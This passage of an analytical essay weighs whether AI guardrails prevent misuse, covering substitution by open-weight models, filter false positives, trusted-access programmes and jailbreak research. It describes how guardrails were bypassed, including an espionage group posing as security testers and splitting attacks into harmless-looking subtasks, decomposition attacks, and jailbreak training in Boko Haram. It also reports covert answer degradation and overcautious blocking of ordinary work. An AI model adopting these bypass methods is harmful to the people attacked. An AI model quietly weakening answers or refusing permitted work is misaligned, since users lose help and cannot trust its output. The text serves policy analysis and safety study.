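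### The case against prohibition, step by step

None of the critics sets out the full argument that guardrails are fruitless, but their claims combine into one:

1. Every guardrail breaks.
2. Determined people get through.
3. Anyone who doesn't get through can find an equally good substitute, such as an open-weight model.
4. Guardrails burden honest users.
5. Therefore prohibiting outputs prevents no harm, and developers should stop doing it.

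A simple formula shows how much work each premise does. Take one person who wants to cause harm. Let M be the harm we would expect with the model's full help, S the harm we would expect with the best substitute, and q the chance that the guardrail keeps the person from getting the model's help. The guardrail then prevents an expected harm of

q × (M − S).

The difference M − S is the model's uplift, measured in harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "marginal risk".

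That every guardrail can be broken shows only that q is less than 1, so a guardrail can still be useful. It prevents no harm only if q is zero or M equals S. If determined people always get through, q is zero for them, but not for everybody else. If a perfect substitute exists, M equals S and the guardrail prevents nothing, even if nobody can break it. The burden on honest users isn't part of the formula. It has to be weighed against the harm prevented, and it would make a guardrail that achieved nothing worse than no guardrail.

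The critics' recommendations need different premises, and some need assumptions that are not on the list.

| Recommendation or verdict | Who holds it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should stop prohibiting outputs | Pliny and John V | Guardrails burden honest users, and either equal substitutes exist or everyone who would do serious harm gets through |
| Businesses should not buy filters for simple chatbots | Schulhoff | Users can get the same output elsewhere |
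| Businesses should limit what an agent can reach | Schulhoff | Every guardrail breaks |
| Safety research has failed | Verdon | Every guardrail breaks, and better research could have prevented this |
| Society should curtail large language models | Marcus | Every guardrail breaks, misuse does great harm, and attackers cannot get an equal model that escapes the restriction |
| Most defences against misuse belong outside the model | Narayanan and Kapoor | Harmful and harmless requests often look alike |

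Pliny's and Marcus's arguments therefore depend on opposite assumptions about whether attackers can switch to another model. If attackers always can, curtailing commercial models won't stop them, and Marcus's proposal would also have to cover every copy of every open-weight model. If they can't, a guardrail on the leading model may prevent a lot of harm.

Pliny's appeal to free information does not depend on whether guardrails work, because someone who thinks prohibition is wrong in principle would object even to an effective guardrail. The appeal is most persuasive for text that a person could also find in a library. It is less persuasive for an agent that breaks into a company's network, because that is an action, and most people who defend free speech accept limits on such actions.

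### What an imperfect guardrail can still do

People who misuse models differ a great deal in how hard they try. Someone who asks for ransomware out of spite or curiosity may drop the idea after a refusal. Schulhoff disputes that guardrails discourage anyone, and says that when his team ran live contests to break them, people kept going until they got through, even if it took a bit longer. But people who enter such a contest have already decided to try, and they face no punishment if someone notices. Their persistence is good evidence about determined attackers but not about casual ones. It is hard for outsiders to establish how many ordinary users give up, because only the developer can see what an account does after a refusal.

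Guardrails also make attackers easier to detect. An attacker who might otherwise get an answer with a single question among millions often has to make many attempts, and the developer may notice any of them. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 1% chance of a ban. An attacker who is blocked twice has about a 2% chance of losing the account, and one who is blocked 200 times has about an 87% chance. The effect is smaller in practice because attackers can open new accounts, and someone who has copied a working jailbreak hardly needs to experiment.

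Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument. They think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into a model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has happened. They add that the risk of suspension or prosecution might deter misuse. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for outsiders to judge how well such monitoring worked.

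Guardrails mainly add delay and expense for skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and told it to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. FAR.AI's lower bound for the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of the older GPT-5.6 Sol by random search was $14,200. If Astra's guardrails were equally strong, getting past them this way would cost more than 80 times as much as the attack itself. But an attacker would pay this only once, and reusing the jailbreak for 100 attacks would bring it down to about $142 per attack. The added cost per attack therefore depends heavily on how soon the developer notices and fixes the vulnerability.

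The test was also easier than a real attack. The simulated network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the model more access at the start than AISI had intended. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's view that safeguards and monitoring are among the barriers still standing between such a result and a real attack, but he doubts that they would meaningfully stop one.

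### How far behind the substitutes are

Most of this matters little if attackers can use something else. According to TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, a summary of another interview with Pliny, malicious users will always move to open models or find another way around. This is plainly true in the case Schulhoff discusses, where a shop puts a chatbot on its website. Filtering out hate speech there does little for the wider world, since customers could get the same text from another chatbot or download a model that writes it.

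The answer is less obvious for the developer of the most capable model available. The natural substitute for that model is an open-weight model, since its guardrails are easy to remove. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, earlier estimated the average lag of open models at three months, based on its index of general capability. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months for the period since January. A four-month lag can mean a considerable difference in ability. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models*,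 from the WeirdML benchmark team, compared results from public and private tests and found that the public ones underestimated the gap by almost a factor of two.

Guardrails are supposed to block particular dangerous abilities, so a lag in those is more relevant than a general average. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways:

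- On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.
- On a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even then.

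In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI did not know whether open models would repeat the jump in ability seen in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The result on the longer attack is also weaker evidence than the results on the short tasks, because AISI has fewer simulations of long attacks.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and estimates differ on how far it trails the leading closed models. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for a browser component in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, and the result would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on this kind of task. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind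 on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry) uses Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability and puts the lag at six to seven months. The security company Irregular gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it refused none of them but completed only three (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

Such scores may overstate how well models find flaws in unfamiliar code. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, because a model that remembers the original can spot what has changed. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison.

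Other evaluations suggest that the leading open-weight model at any given time is only a partial substitute for the strongest closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, but British and American government testers still found it far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

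Open models are less capable than closed ones, but they partly make up for it in convenience. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking work in those tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that did not work on guarded Claude models. (Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent confirmation would be useful.) Open models are also cheap. A long run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker with an undemanding plan may well prefer the weaker model.

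So the substitution premise holds for older abilities. For new hacking abilities, it becomes true after several months. We can learn little from these measurements about biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from its results about anything except hacking.

### What a four-month head start buys

Delay alone may not prevent much harm. If nobody repairs a flaw in a company's server, a guardrail that holds for four months may only postpone the company's data loss from April to August. The delay is most useful if defenders repair such flaws in the meantime.

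Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives defenders unrestricted access, while a guardrail stops everyone else from using this ability. After four months an equally good open model appears, and attackers can find all the flaws that remain. We can measure the danger in flaw-months, the number of flaws attackers can find in each month, added up over time. Suppose also that defenders repair 200 flaws at the end of each month. Without the guardrail, attackers could find 1,000 flaws in the first month, 800 in the second and so on, for a total of 3,000 flaw-months. With the guardrail, they could find only the 200 flaws left in the fifth month, for a total of 200 flaw-months.

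| Repairs per month | Exposure without a guardrail | Exposure with a guardrail that holds for four months | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flaws | 3,000 flaw-months | 200 flaw-months | 93% |
| 50 flaws | 10,500 flaw-months | 6,800 flaw-months | 35% |

The same guardrail helps much more when defenders work quickly. It also doesn't have to hold perfectly. If a public jailbreak worked for half of the third month, when 600 flaws remained, it would add 300 flaw-months. In the faster case the total would rise from 200 to 500, still far below 3,000. The example is too simple in assuming that every attacker can use the open model as soon as it appears and that attackers cannot find the flaws without AI.

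Something similar happened in 2026, though Anthropic used restricted access instead of a guardrail on a public model. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 arrived in August. The figure measures how much the defenders found before then, not how much safer the software was by August, because finding a vulnerability doesn't repair it.

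Once an open model matches a closed one, the closed model's guardrails can't keep its abilities from anyone who can run the open model. They also can't protect people who are slow to install repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments at Epoch AI in which the open model GLM-5.3 was used to study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. No closed model's guardrail could have prevented this. The repairs that defenders make during a head start can even help attackers for a while, if those repairs become public before users receive them.

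How much this matters depends on how much harm the new ability does in practice. In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden change in kind, and over a month after the release of GLM-5.3 he found little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. The disclosures don't settle how much harm the ability does, because defenders find vulnerabilities too, and a disclosure often means that somebody is fixing one.

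Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

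Meanwhile, the closed models keep improving. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take over a simulated network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later took over. Each such advance adds a capability for guardrails to restrict, even as open models make older restrictions less useful. A developer could reasonably relax a restriction once an unguarded model of equal ability is widely available, and concentrate on what only its newest model can do. Even then, a refusal might deter a casual user who would never bother to run an open model.

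### When developers use the same argument

Developers also rely on the substitution premise when they call a jailbreak harmless because attackers can get the same help from other models. If the comparison is accurate, it is a good reason not to panic. But it also means the guardrail was preventing little before anyone broke it, so the developer has less reason to make honest users put up with it.

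The risk added by a jailbreak depends partly on what other models attackers could use. An open-weight model with easily removed safeguards is a real alternative. Another company's closed model is an alternative only if it would answer the request without being jailbroken too. If comparisons ignored guardrails, two companies could each dismiss a jailbreak of their own model by pointing to what the other's could do without them. A fair comparison would give the same task to the jailbroken model and to the other company's model with its safeguards on.

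## Can a filter stop attackers without stopping everyone else?

Guardrails also hurt people who mean no harm. A filter that blocks ransomware may also block a nurse, a programmer or a security team, and the harm to them must be weighed against the harm the filter prevents. The harm to legitimate users is greatest where attackers and defenders need the same help, as they often do in hacking.

### Why the text is not enough

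A company's security tester and a criminal might both ask a model how to gain administrator access from an ordinary employee's account. A filter can't check which of them is asking, so it can only block or allow the request based on the kind of help involved.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, according to how dangerous the activity usually is.

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
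|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by trying to break in | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow (any block is probably a false positive) |

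These categories sort requests by activity, not by who is asking, so the filter blocks some honest work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software. It prohibits those techniques anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. The high-risk category covers much of a professional tester's daily work.

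Requests to find vulnerabilities are especially hard to classify. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, but not the very complex ones that usually only top experts can identify. The same request to check some code for security flaws could turn up either kind, so its category depends on what the model finds and what other models could have found. The boundary moves whenever a more capable model becomes widely available.

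In biology, too, questions about medical research could resemble questions about a weapon. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

### The price of a wider safety margin

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block more honest people than attackers, and making the filter more cautious worsens this. Suppose users send a model one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The filter stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so only about 9% of the blocked requests are malicious.

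The next table compares this filter with a narrower and a wider setting. All the rates are invented.

| Setting | Malicious requests stopped | Malicious requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.2%) | 950 | 50 | 1,998 | 32% |
| Medium margin (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
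| Wide margin (catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 999 | 1 | 49,950 | 2% |

Moving from the narrow to the medium margin blocks about 200 more harmless requests for each additional malicious one it stops. Moving from medium to wide blocks 4,440 more for each one. That may be justified if it keeps someone from building a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if it only prevents one phishing email.

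The table overstates how well filters work in one respect, because it treats every request as a single attempt. An attacker has a strong reason to rephrase a blocked request until something works, while a programmer in a hurry may give up. On the other hand, a block on Fable 5 inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal would, since a less capable model answers instead.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who had no interest in biology.

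### What the published figures show

A filter's false-positive rate is hard to measure because the developer would have to know which blocked requests were harmless. Companies more often publish how much they block in total.

The lowest figures come from Anthropic's filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reported that the filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for their final version. Nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, so these figures should be close to false-positive rates. But it is easier to filter precisely for these weapons, which few people ask about in detail, than for hacking, which overlaps with everyday programming.

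Tech Jack Solutions cites early data from Anthropic in which Fable 5's classifiers sent the user to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken one must be lower. The 5% figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%, because one session may contain many requests. The average is also a poor guide to any particular profession, because a biologist in June would have met the filter almost constantly and a novelist perhaps never.

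In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Many health and classroom questions now get through. The filter got better at telling requests apart, and Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. But Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their research.

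### What Fable 5's users complained about

Some of the blocks at launch were hard to defend. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports from users, including one about a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé. These reports show that mistakes happened but not how often, since people rarely report when a filter works. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, also found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

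The complaint that drew an apology was about secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the model give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell a poor answer from a sabotaged one. Users who don't know about a block may rely on the bad answer instead of going to another model. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic said it would make these interventions visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

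The safeguards also made it difficult for outsiders to measure the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing that triggered its safeguards. On another test, of long agentic tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. These were different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much diversion lowers the pass rate, but it does suggest that the fallback model is worse.

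After Amazon's researchers reported a bypass, Anthropic added a classifier that, by its own account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This gave programmers a new reason to complain in July.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

A filter can block thousands of honest users and still miss an attacker who never sends a suspicious request. Glukhov and colleagues had described how an attacker could ask for the parts of a program separately and then assemble them. Two studies from 2024 tested this approach on real models.

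In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that automatically breaks a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, puts them to a guarded model, and infers the forbidden answer from the replies. The system extracted dangerous knowledge more effectively than conventional jailbreaks. They also argue mathematically that any defence that limits such leakage must make the model less useful, because the same harmless answers help honest users.

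In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt split harmful tasks between two models. A weak model with poor guardrails broke each task into parts. A stronger, well-guarded model solved the parts that were difficult but harmless, and the weak model used those solutions to finish the task. Together they produced hacking scripts and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone.

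The guarded model didn't have to produce anything prohibited in either case, so its guardrails could work as intended and still not prevent the harm. Testing how hard a model is to jailbreak doesn't measure this risk.

Both studies used models that are far out of date, so their success rates probably don't carry over to 2026. Open-weight models have become much better planners since then, which helps the attacker. Developers have also added monitoring across conversations. An attacker can weaken it by spreading requests over several accounts or companies, because no company can see what its competitors' users ask.

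### The argument that strict filters favour attackers

Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs a security company, thinks strict filters slow defenders more than attackers. She makes this argument in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, a July 2026 essay. She had already opposed the June order, and expected that "fixing" the reported jailbreak would make defensive work harder.

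She argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so a filter that interrupts them slows the people who repair software. Attackers can turn to open-weight and foreign models that the filter doesn't affect. The software flaws remain whether or not a model is allowed to find them. Organisations with few security staff suffer most, because they need the help and most will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos models.

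Moussouris cites two earlier attempts to control dual-use technology. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, so web browsers and services shipped with weak ciphers that attackers could exploit. Later she helped renegotiate international export controls on intrusion software, whose first version would have required licences to share urgent information about security flaws. She concludes that excessive controls weaken the side that obeys them. Although one of her headings calls self-limiting models more dangerous than having no guardrails, she would remove only the guardrails that most often obstruct defenders and add heavily to computing costs.

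Anthropic's admission about routine coding supports the first part of her argument. But she doesn't measure how much defensive work was delayed. One of her examples, a question about bee flatulence that triggered a bioweapons filter, is also weak evidence about the cybersecurity filter, because Anthropic had deliberately set the biology filter to block nearly everything.

Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by several months, so her claim about attackers is right only for tasks that open-weight models already do well. On those tasks, the filter merely inconveniences defenders, who often get Opus 4.8's answer instead of Fable 5's.

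Strict filters can also drive away the people whose work they interrupt. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers are leaving American models for open ones, including Chinese models. The American developers then lose customers and the chance to learn from what those researchers discover.

### Judging the user instead of the request

Moussouris wants broad access for defenders, and the developers' answer is trusted access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that risk depends on who is using a model and how, as well as on what the model can do.

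The base-rate example shows why this could work. Suppose vetting reduced the malicious share of requests from 0.1% to 0.001%, or 10 in a million. Out of a million requests, the same filter would then stop about 10 malicious ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones. That is about 1,000 harmless requests blocked for each malicious one, compared with roughly 10 among ordinary users, so there is a good case for relaxing the filter for vetted users. The vetting has to be reliable, though, because anyone who gets through it dishonestly will then face a weaker filter.

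Anthropic shares its Mythos models through its Project Glasswing programme, whose partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Such a small group is easier to supervise, but it leaves out most of the organisations Moussouris is worried about. Membership also didn't guarantee uninterrupted access. After the June order, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 for a set of government-approved US organisations, while still negotiating access for other domestic and international partners.

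Even approved users can run into refusals. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that Mythos Preview refused when staff at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, asked it directly for a demonstration attack on live systems. The model complied with the same request after an unrelated change in its working environment, and a refusal that inconsistent hinders honest users while doing little to stop attackers.

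OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is larger and accepts applications. It started in February 2026, and in April OpenAI announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wants to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

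In August, after what Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes as high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how they differ:

- Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends it for most defenders, for instance to review code, analyse malware or respond to an attack.
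- Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at specialised tasks such as developing exploits.

OpenAI tested ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber on a set of advanced requests, including ways to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a system. Sol completed 1.5% of them, Daybreak Blue 2.0% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference on this test, because the model's own refusal training still blocked nearly everything. OpenAI chose requests that it wants to restrict for the general public, so the 98.5% that Sol didn't complete aren't necessarily false positives. The test also doesn't show how well Daybreak Blue handles the more ordinary defensive work it is meant for.

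Some researchers still consider Blue too limited. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a November 2026 TechCrunch report in which they say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-6 Cyber that month, but initially only for a limited number of Red customers.

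Users accept more supervision in return for fewer restrictions. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. From September it also required individual users to have a physical security key, which makes it harder for a criminal to take over a trusted account. OpenAI may limit access for customers who don't let it retain their data, or who use its models through another company's platform, because it then knows less about what they are doing. This is a drawback for security firms that handle clients' secrets.

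Vetting people also produces false positives, which can be more serious than a blocked request. In August 2026 several researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue. Scott says in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* that all of them were outside the United States and Europe, but this secondhand account is weak evidence of a regional pattern. OpenAI apologised on its support page for a technical error in its verification process and invited the affected users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

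One of them described what happened next in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The user had held approved access for more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and received a message saying that the account was ineligible or that OpenAI couldn't verify the user's identity. OpenAI's explanation doesn't make clear whether its mistake was approving such users or removing them. At the time, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff couldn't overrule or explain its decisions.

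## Have bypassed guardrails led to real harm?

The burden on honest users is easier to justify if people who bypass guardrails go on to do serious damage. Some hackers have, using commercial models to break into companies and government agencies and steal data, sometimes after persisting until the model stopped refusing. The evidence about weapons is thinner. In both fields, it is hard to tell how much of the damage would have happened anyway.

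### What a screenshot proves

When someone posts a jailbreak, the evidence is usually a screenshot of the model's answer. Suppose it shows instructions for making an explosive. A reader might draw three conclusions:

- The model produced something that its developer prohibits.
- The instructions are correct and complete enough to work.
- They give an attacker something that would otherwise have been out of reach.

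The screenshot shows only that the model produced prohibited output, and only if nobody edited the image. An expert would have to check whether the instructions work, because most readers wouldn't notice a wrong quantity or a missing step. To find out whether they help an attacker, someone would have to compare them with what the same person could have got from a search engine, a textbook or another model. Hacking code is easier to check than chemistry instructions, because testers can run it against a practice system and see whether it breaks in.

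### Empty and degraded answers

Researchers, like readers of screenshots, have overestimated how well jailbreaks work. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that papers on jailbreaks often claimed success rates near 100% and that many of them substantially exaggerated. There was no standard test, so each team chose its own forbidden questions and scoring method. The paper introduced a benchmark, StrongREJECT, whose automated scores agreed with human judgments better than earlier methods did. It also found that jailbreaks that bypass a model's refusal training tend to make the model less capable.

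Even StrongREJECT doesn't score whether an answer is true. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints the instructions for StrongREJECT's automated judge, which is a language model. The judge marks whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer was, choosing the higher rating when in doubt. It must also comment on any errors, but it doesn't score correctness separately. A confident, detailed and wrong recipe could therefore score well if the judge missed the mistake.

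*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures correctness directly. This is difficult because a model that refuses a question gives no answer to compare with the jailbroken one. The researchers therefore started with a model that answered freely and recorded how often it was right. They then made it refuse the same questions and jailbroke it. One experiment used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with two sets of questions that have known answers, one on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction and one on school mathematics. The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

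tax = (B − J) / B

B is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and J is its accuracy when a jailbreak succeeds. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

The loss in answer quality from jailbreaking doesn't always persist in newer models. The best jailbreak OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol left the model's score on hacking tasks almost unchanged, with a jailbreak tax of 0.7%. A cruder jailbreak might damage the answers more, but a developer can't assume that a bypass will spoil them.

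### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of misuse. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, bypassed the guardrails of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The group used it against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the output was unreliable, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

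The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the instance working on it lacked the context that would have revealed its purpose. Glukhov and colleagues had described much the same weakness two years earlier.

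Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This is a share of the activity and not necessarily of the difficulty, since people had designed the system that directed Claude.

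Anthropic doesn't say how often Claude refused or how long the refusals delayed the attackers. Monitoring did more to stop them. The sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By then the attackers had stolen data, and there was evidence that they had passed their access to other teams, which banning Claude accounts could not reverse.

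Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. The jailbreak may not have caused these errors, because language models also make things up when they haven't been jailbroken.

Outsiders have to take much of this account on trust. AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that some researchers urge caution because the account has had little independent validation. Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could look for in their own records. Anthropic also used the report to recommend Claude for cyber defence, so it had some interest in making the model look powerful. But it also had an obvious reason not to invent the story, because a report that spies used its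 product could hurt its reputation.

Even if every reported detail is right, the group might have carried out the attacks without Claude. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and a well-funded state group can hire skilled people. Claude probably helped it work faster and attack more targets at once.

### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

In their article on disclosure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals as evidence that people already abuse jailbreaks.

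The claim about Boko Haram comes from a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions. Some said foreign operatives held training sessions between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. Both factions set up AI units, which managed accounts on several platforms. If a model refused a request, trained members tried to get around the restriction, asked the outside trainers for help or switched accounts.

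Former members said they had asked for help with explosives, weapons and attack planning, and one said the group's bombs had become more powerful as a result. Other uses would probably not have needed a jailbreak. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* reports that fighters asked AI how to jump a defensive trench on motorcycles. They modified the motorcycles and practised, sometimes fatally, before carrying out a successful attack. A guardrail that blocked questions about motorcycle jumps would almost certainly block stunt riders too.

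The study is good evidence that an organised group learned to get past guardrails, but weaker evidence of how much this helped the group. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and did not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Interviews also give a less precise record of the models' answers than chat logs would.

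Google said its experts had reviewed the work and found that the responses were not specific or detailed enough to lead to misuse. Meta objected that the research relied on older models. The methods that former members described generally date from 2024 or earlier, so they may not work on current models.

Terrorists may often not need a jailbreak. The Indian Express also reports that Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit, tested more than two dozen leading models with thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The models fully refused only 57% of the time. They declined about 80% of the prompts about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. These figures don't show whether the remaining answers were correct or useful. Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist groups at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, found that suspected Islamic State supporters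 in America and Western Europe had used ChatGPT to look for targets and ways of attacking them, but none of these inquiries had led to a successful plot.

### Criminals who kept trying

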